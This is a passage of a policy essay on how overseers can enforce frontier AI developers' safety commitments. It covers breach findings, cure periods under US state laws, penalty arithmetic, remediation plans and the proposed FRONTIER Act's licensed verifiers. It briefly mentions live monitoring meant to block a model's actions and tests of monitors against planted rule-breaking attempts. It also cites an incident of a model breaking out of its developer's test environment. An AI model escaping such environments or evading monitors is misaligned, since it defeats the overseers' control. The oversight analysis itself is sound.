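An overseer could enforce the stricter reading through a binding clarification, which rules on what the clause requires from now on, or a finding of breach, which also covers what the developer has already done. Suppose an overseer had ruled on 1 March 2026 that the safeguards were due regardless of the model's autonomy. Under a clarification, OpenAI would have had to install live monitoring or stop large-scale internal use of the model, but it would have owed nothing for February and had no breach on its record.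 A finding of breach would have started a cure period, with a penalty if OpenAI missed the deadline. The breach would have gone on its record even if it met the deadline.

A clarification is quicker because the overseer only has to interpret the text, not prove what the model could do or what monitoring was running on a given day. The developer also has less reason to fight it. But if clarifications are always available, the developer can breach each vague clause once without penalty. It may also rewrite the clause in response to match its own reading, as SB 53 permits.

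A fair way to choose between a clarification and a finding is to look at when the developer raised its doubt. The overseer should give a clarification if the developer asked before acting, but make a finding if it asked only after releasing the model, with a lower penalty if the developer acted in good faith. OpenAI published its note with the release, so nobody outside the company had time to object. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before releasing the model.

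Even careful drafting can't remove every doubt about whether a commitment has been missed. The framework's higher "Critical" level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. After the July attack, Johnston thought the models met the standard on a plain reading, but conceded that the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough to count. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models met the standard, although by September it had rated Astra as Critical.

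### What reviewers and auditors certify

Many of these arguments could happen before a release if someone turned the framework into specific checks. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways for an outside reviewer to grade a company's compliance. One is to grade each commitment as written, for example as "compliant", "partially-compliant" or "noncompliant". This takes few resources and is easy for outsiders to follow, but the grade will be vague if the commitment is.

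Another option is to translate each commitment into controls, concrete measures that either exist or do not. For a commitment to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release, the controls might be naming two staff members to monitor it and reviewing the threats every quarter. The reviewer then checks a random sample of controls. The most elaborate method scores each process on a five-level scale of maturity, from improvised to optimised, and usually counts the third level as a pass. It costs the most, and Homewood and colleagues think it probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

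Controls suit a cure period best because, when one fails, the developer knows exactly what to fix. In the Codex case, a control might have read: "Live monitoring that can block actions covers all large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity." Whoever wrote that sentence would have had to decide whether to add "and capable of long-range autonomy", so OpenAI would have found the ambiguity before a watchdog did.

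The grade matters more if it is public and has consequences. Homewood and colleagues describe disclosure options ranging from complete secrecy to a detailed report with planned follow-up. Their middle option is to publish the overall result and share a summary privately with governments and major customers. The public would then learn that a company had failed, but not in what respect. Only the detailed report would be of much use to an overseer drafting a notice.

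A company can also tie the review's result to its release decisions. It can proceed whatever the result, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. Even the most demanding package that Homewood and colleagues suggest requires compliance only in key areas. They want the company to name those areas, and the actions it would delay, before the review begins, which prevents it from deciding afterwards that a failed area was minor. But the company may still act only on findings it agrees with, and it has a strong incentive to accept a hasty fix so that it can release the model. An independent body should therefore decide when the delay ends.

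These reviews are voluntary, unlike the yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. If it has not, the auditor must explain each deviation in the report and recommend improvements, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The report must also cover the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

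The word "substantially" gives the auditor a lot of discretion over which lapses are too small to matter. A yearly audit may also not find a skipped test until many months after the model's release. Still, a signed list of deviations would give the Attorney General a much firmer basis for a notice than a watchdog's comparison of public documents. After a bad audit, the Attorney General has to bring a civil action to obtain a penalty, which can be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

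### Four kinds of breach

Once an overseer has established a breach, it must decide whether more time would help. The table groups breaches by what was missing and gives a question an overseer could use to identify each kind.

| Kind of breach | Test | Can the developer cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Late paperwork | Can the developer produce dated records showing that it did the work on time? | Yes, by publishing |
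| Missing evaluation | Did the developer release or use the model without a test it had promised to run first? | Only if the late test shows that the model was below the danger threshold |
| Missing safeguard on a released model | Is the model in use without a protection that the framework requires for it? | For the future only, and only if the developer can restrict the model during the repair |
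| False statement | Was a statement about risk or compliance untrue when the developer made it, and should the developer have known? | No, unless the mistake was reasonable and made in good faith |

An overseer should request dated records first, because outsiders can't tell late paperwork from a missing evaluation. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it without a report, and if that is true, only the paperwork was late. OpenAI's missing risk tiers could be late paperwork or a missing evaluation. An overseer could find out which in days by asking for the loss-of-control assessments and checking when OpenAI wrote them.

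A developer can cure a missed evaluation only if the late test shows that the model is well below the danger threshold, in which case the omission never put the public at risk. If the model is above the threshold, the developer has had a dangerous model in use without the required protections, and the case becomes one of a missing safeguard. Because nobody knows the result in advance, the developer should limit access to the model until the test is complete. A developer that has published the weights cannot limit access, so for open models a skipped test should count as incurable.

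The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation concerns a missing safeguard. OpenAI could have cured this going forward by adding live monitoring, since the model ran on systems the company controlled and such monitoring was technically possible. But each day without the safeguard exposes people to the risk it was meant to reduce, so the cure period should be short and the model's use should be restricted in the meantime. If harm has already occurred, adding monitoring late does not help the victims, so the overseer should move directly to a penalty.

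False statements need the harshest treatment, because the tests for the other three kinds rely partly on what the developer tells the overseer. A company that backdates a test record can make a missing evaluation look like late paperwork. A correction fixes the public record, but it cannot undo decisions that customers or officials made based on the original statement. If a company could cure a lie by retracting it once caught, it would risk little by lying. A prompt correction should be enough for honest mistakes.

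### Credit for coming forward

Developers will always know about more breaches than anyone else, so detecting breaches depends heavily on whether developers report them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has rewarded companies for reporting their own violations since the 1990s. Under its Audit Policy, last revised in 2000, a company must disclose a violation in writing within 21 days of discovering that it has, or may have, occurred, and must normally correct it within 60 days. If the company meets all of the policy's conditions, the EPA waives the part of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of the offence. If it meets all of them except the requirement to have found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, the EPA reduces that part by 75%.

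To get the credit, the company must find the violation voluntarily, not through monitoring that the law already requires, and must disclose it before the agency or an outside complainant would probably have found it. It gets no credit if the same or a closely related violation occurred at the same site in the previous three years, or if the violation caused serious actual harm. The EPA can also recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rule.

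If these rules had applied to AI, the words "may have" would have started OpenAI's 21-day reporting period when it realised that its framework could require the missing safeguards. OpenAI could have reported the doubt without admitting a breach. The rule on voluntary discovery would deny credit for anything found by Illinois's compulsory audit, which would give developers a reason to look for problems before the audit.

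The credit for self-reporting must be larger when the developer is less likely to get caught. As before, let F be the penalty and p the chance that an overseer discovers the breach unaided. If self-reporting cuts the penalty by a share c, a developer that reports faces a penalty of (1 − c)F, while one that stays silent faces an expected penalty of pF. Reporting gives the lower expected penalty when c is greater than 1 − p. A 75% reduction is enough only if the developer thinks it has more than a 25% chance of getting caught, which is plausible for a missing report but less so for a skipped internal test.

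A full waiver makes reporting attractive at any p, but it lets the developer keep what it gained from the breach, B. Suppose the overseer waives the whole penalty for developers that report but always takes back B once it learns of a breach. A developer that reports loses B, and one that stays silent expects to lose p(F + B), so reporting is cheaper only when p is greater than B/(F + B). With a penalty of $1 million and a gain of $200,000, the developer must think its chance of getting caught is above about 17%. If the gain was $10 million from an early release, the threshold rises to 91%. Waiving a small fine gives a company little reason to report when it gained far more from the breach. Mowshowitz wrote that fines in the low millions would not be worth delaying GPT-5.3-Codex by even a day.

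In a study of the EPA's policy, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that voluntarily disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their attention away from these facilities, and the results suggest they were right to do so. But because the companies chose to come forward, some of the improvement may reflect the kind of company that reports rather than the effect of reporting.

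Pfaff and Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), found that the violations companies disclosed under the EPA's policy were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself, and many concerned reporting and record-keeping. AI developers may follow the same pattern, as Anthropic did when it disclosed its three-day delay. An overseer that offers credit for self-reporting should therefore expect to hear mostly about minor violations such as late paperwork, and will still need auditors and whistleblowers to find serious ones such as skipped tests.

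## How long a developer gets to put it right

A developer's time to respond to an overseer's notice depends on which law it has broken. Texas and Colorado have AI laws with 60-day cure periods, but those laws do not cover the safety frameworks and transparency reports that frontier developers must produce. The California, New York and Illinois laws that do cover them contain no cure period.

### Cure periods in US law

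The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, bans AI systems built for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide or unlawful discrimination. The state's Attorney General must tell a company in writing which provisions it has allegedly broken, then wait 60 days before suing. The company avoids the lawsuit if, in that time, it fixes the violation, confirms the fix in writing, supplies documents showing how it made the fix, and changes its internal policies to prevent another violation.

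A company that does not cure a violation faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 if a court finds that the violation was curable, and $80,000 to $200,000 if it was not. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. A company that breaches its written statement to the Attorney General faces the same $10,000 to $12,000 penalty, which does little to deter it from claiming a repair it has not made.

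The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people, for example in education or employment. The Attorney General must offer a company 60 days to cure a violation, but only if a cure seems possible. A company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly has no right to that time. The cure provision expires on 1 January 2030.

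Privacy law has a longer history with cure periods. Under the original California Consumer Privacy Act, reproduced in Justia's *2019 California Code* (2019), a business broke the law only if it failed to cure an alleged violation within 30 days of notice. A later amendment removed the right to cure, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Data Privacy FAQs* explains. The state's privacy agency can still choose to give a business time, and may consider whether the business meant to break the law and whether it tried to fix the problem before hearing from the agency, according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023).

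Oregon also let its 30-day right to cure expire, on 1 January 2026. On the same day, Connecticut's Attorney General gained discretion over whether to offer a cure for violations of its rules on minors' data. These states treated the right to cure as help for companies adjusting to a new law. That reasoning is weaker for a duty as simple as publishing a report on release day, because a developer can learn to do that in one release cycle. It is stronger for testing duties, because the tests keep changing.

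| Law | Time to cure | Who decides whether to allow it | When the right ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI law | 60 days from notice | The company has a right to it | No end date |
| Colorado AI law | 60 days from receipt of notice | The Attorney General, by judging whether a cure is possible | 1 January 2030 |
| California privacy law, original version | 30 days from notice | The company had a right to it | Ended by amendment |
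| California privacy law, current version | No fixed time | The privacy agency | Not applicable |
| Oregon privacy law | 30 days from notice | The Attorney General, by judging whether a cure was possible | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | None | The Attorney General can choose to wait before suing | Not applicable |

Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, in a civil action (California Legislature). The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version of the final RAISE text, provides that the Attorney General "may" sue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also gives the Attorney General sole power to seek the main penalties. An Attorney General in any of these states could send a letter, allow 30 days and sue only if the developer did nothing. But developers have no right to that time, and the three frontier-AI laws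 give no criteria for when to allow it or how much to allow.

New York and Illinois come closest to a cure period in their rules on disclosure statements, the filings that identify a large developer and its owners. After notice and a hearing, the state can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement or correct false information in one. Correcting the problem quickly limits the total charge but does not cancel it.

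### When the order is to stop at once

California gave xAI no cure period in January 2026, after reports that people were using its Grok model to "undress" women and children in ordinary photographs. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), Rob Bonta told the company on 16 January to immediately stop creating and distributing nonconsensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. The company had five days to confirm what steps it was taking, but was not permitted to continue in the meantime.

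xAI said that month that it had added measures to reject requests for sexualised images of real people. But on 17 February, 27 days after the five-day deadline, Bonta was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Bonta said that xAI still allowed paying subscribers to generate some sexualised content, and that stopping would not earn the company "a pass on what you did".

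The letter relied on laws about sexual images and unfair competition, not SB 53, but the same approach would suit a missing safeguard on a released model. The overseer can require the developer to stop the dangerous use at once and allow separate time for the permanent repair. Texas's AI law makes this harder because the Attorney General must wait 60 days before suing under any of its bans, including the one on systems built solely to produce child sexual abuse material. Prosecutors could act sooner only under other laws, such as the criminal code.

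### How often companies meet the deadline

The best-known cure rate comes from California's privacy law. In July 2021, a year after enforcement began, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that 75% of the companies that had received a notice changed their practices within 30 days (Duball, in *California attorney general offers CCPA enforcement update, launches reporting tool*). The final rate may have been higher, because the other 25% were either still within their 30 days or under investigation (Holland & Knight, 2021). The announcement didn't include the total number of notices, so the 75% could mean 15 companies out of 20 or 150 out of 200.

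It is also unclear how much a company had to do to cure a violation. Bonta's office warned that a cure "may require more than just starting to comply with the law", according to the copy of its guidance in Reflectiz's *CCPA Enforcement Case Examples*. In practice, starting to comply was sometimes enough. JD Supra's *Worth the Wait* describes a data broker that had sold personal information without giving people the required opt-out link. After the notice, the broker added the link to its homepage, which did nothing for people whose information it had already sold.

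Connecticut's legislature required the state's Attorney General to publish, by February 2024, the number of notices sent under the Connecticut Data Privacy Act, the nature of each violation and the number of cures (Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Releases Report on Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2024)). In the law's first six months, the office sent just over a dozen violation notices and other requests for information, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Ten cure notices concerned privacy policies that were confusing or missing (Law360's *Conn. Data Privacy Enforcement Takeaways For Cos* (2024)).

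Oregon sent 21 cure letters in its first six months and had closed all 21 cases by the time it reported on them, according to White & Case's *Oregon releases report on the first six months*. An office can close a case without a cure, for example because the company turns out not to owe the duty. The Oregon Department of Justice's *OCPA Six Month Enforcement Report* (2025) says only that "many" companies took prompt steps. After a year the state had received 214 complaints and had opened and closed 38 matters, in which it sent cure notices and broader requests for information (Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Releases One Year Report on Oregon Consumer Privacy Act*). Neither count of closed cases shows what share of companies fixed the problem on time.

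These results suggest that most companies will correct a web page when a regulator asks. They are much weaker evidence that a developer would run a biological-risk test it had skipped, which takes longer and could lead it to withdraw its product. The states also chose which companies to notify, and may have picked the violations that were easiest to see and fix.

Missing clinical trial results are a closer parallel to a missing safety report. Under a 2007 federal law, the sponsors of many drug trials must post their results on a public website, normally within a year of finishing the main data collection. If a sponsor does not, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can send a notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to submit the results before it risks a further penalty of up to $10,000 a day, a figure that rises with inflation. The 30-day deadline does little for the public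 if the FDA takes years to send the notice. It sent its first formal notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law, although it had sent preliminary warning letters before that.

Colorado's law should eventually produce better evidence on AI companies. From January 2028, its Attorney General must report each year how many cure periods the office offered, how many companies failed to fix the violation in time, and how many violations the office considered incurable. The reports will give separate figures for developers and for the companies that use their systems. A similar rule for frontier developers would also need to require figures for each kind of breach, because an overall cure rate could be high if developers usually fixed missing web pages but rarely fixed missing tests.

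### What delay is worth

A cure period can make it profitable for a developer to break a commitment and wait to be caught. Suppose a developer releases a model without first running an evaluation it had promised. The release earns it g per day, an overseer takes L days to detect the breach and send a notice, and the developer then has T days to cure it without penalty. If the developer uses all the time available, it earns g(L + T).

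With illustrative values of g = $200,000, L = 40 and T = 60, the developer earns $20 million and pays nothing. If it had missed the deadline, it would have owed at most $1 million, or five days' earnings, for a first violation under any of the three frontier-AI laws. The assumed g is modest, at about 15% of daily revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large developer, with annual revenue of $500 million (about $1.4 million a day).

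The formula overstates the gain for a developer that would have passed the test. If the test takes 14 days, skipping it gains only 14 days of sales, or $2.8 million, because the developer would have been selling the model from day 15 anyway. The developer gains all 100 days of sales only if the test would have kept the model off the market. A long free cure period is therefore worth most to a developer that expects to fail, and that developer's model is the one the public most needs tested.

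Abolishing the cure period would solve only part of the problem, because much of it comes from the low penalty and slow detection. Even if the developer had to withdraw the model on the day of the notice and pay the full $1 million, it would still keep $7 million from the 40 days before anyone noticed.

The table shows how several changes to the rules would affect this developer. It assumes that the test would have blocked the release and that the developer cures the breach on the last permitted day, unless the rule ends use of the model sooner.

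| Rule (illustrative figures) | The developer earns | It pays | It keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free 60-day cure | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Free 30-day cure | $14 million | $0 | $14 million |
| Charge of $200,000 for each day before notice, then a free 60-day cure | $20 million | $8 million | $12 million |
| Public notice that halves daily earnings during a free 60-day cure | $14 million | $0 | $14 million |
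| No second cure: use ends at notice, with a $3 million penalty | $8 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| Penalty of $40,000 a day, starting after the 60-day deadline | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| No use of the model during the cure, and a charge of $200,000 for each day before notice | $8 million | $8 million | $0 |

Charging for the days before notice removes the reward for going undetected, but the developer still profits from the cure period. The charge also has to account for the chance that nobody ever finds the breach. If the overseer catches only half of such breaches, the daily charge must be at least $400,000 to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. The $1 million limit in SB 53 would rule this out unless a court counted each day as a separate violation, and the statute doesn't specify whether it should. An overseer would also have to estimate g, perhaps from the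 model's sales.

Public notice lets customers protect themselves and gives a developer reason to finish the repair early. California's privacy regulators generally kept their investigations private, so a company could cure a violation without its customers finding out. But a public notice names a company before any court has found it at fault, and a detailed description of a missing safeguard could help attackers. The overseer could immediately publish the notice's date and the duty in question, but withhold the technical details until the repair is complete. In the example, though, publicity would have to cost the developer $20 million to cancel its gain, and business customers may not leave over a missing document.

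Allowing only one cure per developer limits how often it can profit this way. But the developer still gains $20 million from the first breach, and $5 million from the second even after paying the $3 million penalty that New York and Illinois allow for later violations. The rule also gives developers more reason to hide small lapses, because a developer that uses its one cure on a late web page has none left for a more complicated mistake later.

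Daily penalties after the deadline don't affect a developer that finishes on day 60. They can prevent an overrun only if they exceed g, the amount the developer earns each day by continuing. Texas's highest daily rate, $40,000, is a fifth of g. At that rate, a developer that overran by 30 days would earn another $6 million and pay $1.2 million in penalties. The $1,000 a day that New York and Illinois charge for a missing disclosure statement would not change the developer's decision.

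The rule in the last row of the table works because the developer cannot profit from the model while it runs the late test and must give up what it earned before the notice. A cure period can still help the developer under this rule by sparing it a further penalty. If the developer did the tests on time and only the paperwork is late, stopping use of the model would be excessive, and a small daily charge from the due date would be enough to encourage prompt publication.

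### Cure periods and release cycles

A cure period also has to be short compared with the time between models. Otherwise the developer may replace the model before the deadline, and a repair to the old one will protect few people. OpenAI announced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November, GPT-5.2 on 11 December and GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, with gaps of 97, 29 and 56 days. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days apart. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came 93 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

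Even if the cure period started on the release date, a 30-day period would have outlasted one of these five intervals, and a 60-day period two. In practice it would start later, because no overseer can send a notice on the day of release. If detection takes 40 days, as in the example above, a 60-day period would end on day 100, after all five successors had arrived. A 30-day period would end on day 70, after two of them had arrived.

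Shortening the period further would get finished documents published sooner but would not help with tests that take weeks. An overseer could instead make the deadline the earlier of a fixed date and the developer's next frontier release. A developer that owed a report on one model would then have to publish it before launching the next. This gives the developer a reason to finish the report promptly and prevents it from releasing a series of models that all lack the same evaluation. The rule would need an exception for security fixes, since delaying them could leave users less safe.

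The deadline should depend on how much work is left. About two weeks seems ample for a developer that already has its test results, since Google published its short Gemini 2.5 Pro report roughly that long after saying publicly that it had tested the model. Thirty days is reasonable if the developer still has to write the document. If it has to run new tests, the overseer should ask how long they will take and restrict the model until they are complete. A single 60-day period, as in Texas and Colorado, is too long for publishing existing results and may be too short for running new tests.

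### When the clock should start, and when to extend it

In Texas the 60 days begin when the Attorney General provides the notice, while in Colorado they begin when the company receives it. The difference is usually small, but a company could argue that a notice went to the wrong office. Large frontier developers will find that hard to argue in New York and Illinois, where the disclosure statement must name a main contact and two backups. An overseer could treat a notice as received on the day it emails all three contacts.

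The deadline for a repair should run from the day the developer receives the notice, because a company cannot respond to an allegation it has not seen. Any daily charge should run from the breach itself, since the public's exposure began then. This also gives a developer that discovers its own lapse a reason to fix it immediately instead of waiting for the notice. The charge could start with the notice instead if the developer could not reasonably have known that it had an obligation, for example because nobody had yet clarified what a new rule meant.

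Developers will sometimes dispute that there was a breach, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. If an objection paused the clock, the developer in the example would gain $200,000 for each day of argument. A fast ruling would be better than a pause. Texas lets a company it has sued ask for an expedited hearing if the company believes in good faith that it hasn't broken any rules. An AI regulator could offer the same during the cure period and refund any charges if the developer wins.

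Some developers will need more time even when they act in good faith. California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers sue employers over labour violations, offers a model. Under the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Modified Proposed Regulatory Text* (2026), the agency can decide that an employer's first cure is insufficient but allow more time to complete it. The employer must file another notice when it finishes. Extra time would be useful for AI developers because a first attempt will often solve only part of the problem. xAI, for instance, could have replaced the placeholder thresholds in its framework within 30 days and asked for longer to finish the rest.

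An extension is justified when the remaining work cannot go faster, for example because an outside laboratory has no earlier opening or because a first test has shown that a second is necessary. The developer should ask before the deadline and show what it has completed. A shortage of staff is a weak reason if the company has moved those staff to its next launch. In the example, each extra 30 days that the model stays in use is worth $6 million to the developer, so an overseer that grants an extension for a missing test should keep the model's restrictions in place until the test is finished.

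## Remediation plans and proof that they were carried out

An overseer that gives a developer more time needs a way to tell whether the developer is using that time to fix the problem. If only a web page is missing, the overseer can check whether it has been published. Larger repairs need a remediation plan, which the developer should write in the first days of the cure period.

### What a usable plan contains

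A remediation plan should begin with the cause of the breach, because the right fix depends on it. Suppose a developer released a model without a promised biological-risk test. If its outside laboratory was fully booked, the developer needs a second laboratory. If managers moved the launch forward and dropped the test, the developer needs a rule that no model can launch without the test result. Running the missed test late fixes neither problem, so the next model could also be released untested.

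The plan also needs a safeguard, such as limiting access to the model or switching off one of its abilities, to protect the public until the permanent repair is ready. It then needs to list the steps, each with a date and a named owner who has the authority to carry it out. A safety researcher can't own the step "restrict access" if only the head of product can order it.

A remediation plan should define completion in terms an outsider can check, such as "live monitoring covers all internal use of the model and blocks at least 95 of 100 planted attempts to break the rules". Developers will be tempted to write something vaguer, such as "improving monitoring", which has no clear end point. The developer should set the required number before it runs the test, because otherwise it could choose one it has already reached. Someone outside the company should then confirm the result from the logs,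 since a summary can leave out the failures.

The table compares plans for two breaches, with illustrative dates counted from the notice.

| Part of the plan | Missing safety report | Skipped biological-risk test |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The launch checklist did not include publication | Managers moved the launch forward and dropped the test |
| Interim safeguard | None, if dated records show that the tests are complete | Limit access and block detailed biology questions |
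| Dated steps | Publish by day 14 | Limit access on day 1, agree the method by day 7, finish the test by day 28 |
| Owner | The executive who approves releases | An executive who can withdraw the model |
| Test of completion | The report contains every item the commitment lists | The model scores below a danger threshold set in advance |
| Outside check | The overseer compares the report with the test records | A verifier inspects the logs and repeats part of the test by day 42 |

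The plan for the skipped test must also cover what happens if the model fails. The developer might promise to withdraw the model, or to keep it restricted until stronger safeguards are in place. If the plan doesn't specify this, the developer will decide after seeing the result, when customers already depend on the model.

A rushed test can also understate what a model can do, as some of Anthropic's tests may have. The plan should therefore specify which version of the model the testers will use, which tools the model will have, and how long the testers will spend trying to get dangerous answers from it.

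Some repairs need a second check months later, because a developer can switch a safeguard off again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it uses. An increase like that gives any developer a lasting reason to cut back the safeguard once the overseer has closed the case.

### The sequence in the FRONTIER Act

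A bill now before the US Congress would turn this kind of follow-up into a legal process with deadlines. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, argued that incidents such as a model breaking out of its developer's test environment "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

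The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places its strictest duties on "very large" developers, those that over three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent verifier, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate, including for models that only its own staff use. Smaller developers with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks.

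If a verifier finds a weakness, it recommends corrective actions and sends its report to the developer and the government at the same time. The deadlines in the table run from the day the developer receives that report. The faster track applies when the verifier learns something that overturns an earlier report, such as a new model ability.

| Step | Regular report | New finding |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier reports | At least every six months | Within 7 days of reaching its conclusion |
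| Developer describes its repairs to the verifier | By day 14 | By day 7 |
| Verifier gives a signed opinion on whether the repairs are adequate | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
| Developer reports to the government | By day 30 | By day 21 |
| Developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the verifier's report | By day 30 | No requirement |

Suppose a regular report reaches a developer on 1 March and recommends live monitoring of all internal use. The developer must describe its planned repairs by 15 March, and the verifier must give its opinion by 22 March at the latest. The government must receive the developer's report by 31 March. The bill therefore requires a plan within a month, but it sets no date by which the monitoring must work.

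It also requires much less than a usable plan. The developer must describe only the action it "has taken or intends to take", and does not have to give dates, name a person responsible or include an interim safeguard. On the regular track, the government must receive the verifier's opinion of the repairs but not necessarily the developer's description of them. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system, could require that description by regulation.

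The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to check whether a developer has carried out its repairs. Without one, the next full report in the example might not arrive until September. The wording appears to allow the Under Secretary to use a verifier other than the one the developer hired, which would be useful if the first had approved a weak plan.

### What the penalties cover

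Under the bill's penalty clause for this process, a very large developer can owe up to $1 million for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The clause applies to a developer that fails to hire a verifier, denies it access, misses a reporting step, refuses an extra assessment or fails to publish. It also covers a material misrepresentation or omission in the regular report to the government. It does not cover failure to carry out the repairs, and nothing else in the verification section requires the developer to complete them.

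Suppose the developer in the example wrote in March that it intended to install the monitoring by June, then did nothing. If the verifier concludes on 1 July that the statement is no longer accurate, it has until 8 July to send a supplemental report. That report starts the faster track, which requires a new description by 15 July and a report to the government by 29 July. The developer could meet both deadlines by promising the monitoring for December. It would pay nothing for the missing safeguard, but it could owe up to $1 million a day from 16 July if it sent no description.

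The government could still penalise the developer if it could prove that the March report was misleading from the start. It would be much harder to penalise a developer that sincerely meant to follow its plan and later dropped it. If the missing monitoring created an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against the model, but many broken safety commitments fall well short of creating such a risk.

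The bill provides one indirect route to a penalty. It requires developers to "implement" and "comply with" their published frameworks, again with fines of up to $1 million a day. If the developer added the monitoring to its framework, failing to install it would be a violation. But the verifier can only recommend adding it, and the developer could later remove the promise if it published a justification within 30 days.

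The bill's drafters foresaw that developers might ignore their verifiers. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it has approved turns out to be inadequately protected, but it keeps the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. The bill does not penalise the developer for that failure.

Congress could close the gap by requiring the developer to complete the repairs it proposed and the verifier judged adequate. This would be fairer than making every recommendation binding, which would let a private firm write orders backed by daily fines. The developer could still substitute a better repair if the verifier agreed. The Under Secretary might achieve much the same result by adding a promise to finish agreed repairs to the bill's minimum requirements for frameworks. A developer that left repairs unfinished could then face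 a fine of $1 million a day, five times the $200,000 that the developer in the earlier example earned each day from its untested model.

The gap also matters at the state level, because the bill would restrict state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of laws this clause targets.

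### The case for licensed verifiers, and the doubts

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill largely because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Tests that suit today's models will go out of date, and a licensed verifier can replace them without waiting for Congress. He expects verification work to attract engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and staff from government safety institutes. The idea of licensed verifiers builds on the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

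Some critics of an earlier draft also view the new bill more favorably. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called that draft "net-negative as written", but described the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "meaningfully better". Both were judging the whole bill, and much of the earlier criticism had been about the draft's limits on state law, so their praise is weak evidence that the verifiers would work.

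King argues that verifiers will do careful work because they need a good reputation and could lose their licences. But concern for reputation could also make them lenient. He notes that no developer wants a slow or expensive verifier, and a developer with a launch waiting may also prefer one that approves repairs easily. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

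The bill contains some protection against this. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the verifier is independent of the AI industry. Developers cannot tie a compliance auditor's pay to its findings, although the bill leaves the equivalent rules for verifiers to later regulations. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct. Few firms might take the job without that immunity, since one disaster could bankrupt them. With it, the main threat to a verifier is losing its licence. The government may hesitate to revoke a licence if there are only two or three verifiers and every very large developer must have one.

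The standard verifiers apply is also loose. A developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so two competent verifiers could disagree about the same repair. A precise test of completion in the remediation plan would at least settle whether the developer did what it promised, even if the verifiers still disagreed about whether that was enough.

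King himself would change who the bill covers. A company that spends far more than $10 billion on AI but has no revenue yet would not face verification, because the bill covers only companies with both spending and revenue. The government could also raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it, so a developer that learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power could cease to be covered.

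### Late accounts and loose door panels

Nasdaq, the US stock exchange, puts more pressure on companies to finish their repairs. Until 2008, a listed company that was late with one of its regular financial reports received a delisting letter at once and could get more time only after a hearing, as Cydney Posner of the law firm Cooley explains. Nasdaq then let its staff accept a company's plan to comply and allow up to 180 days from the report's original due date.

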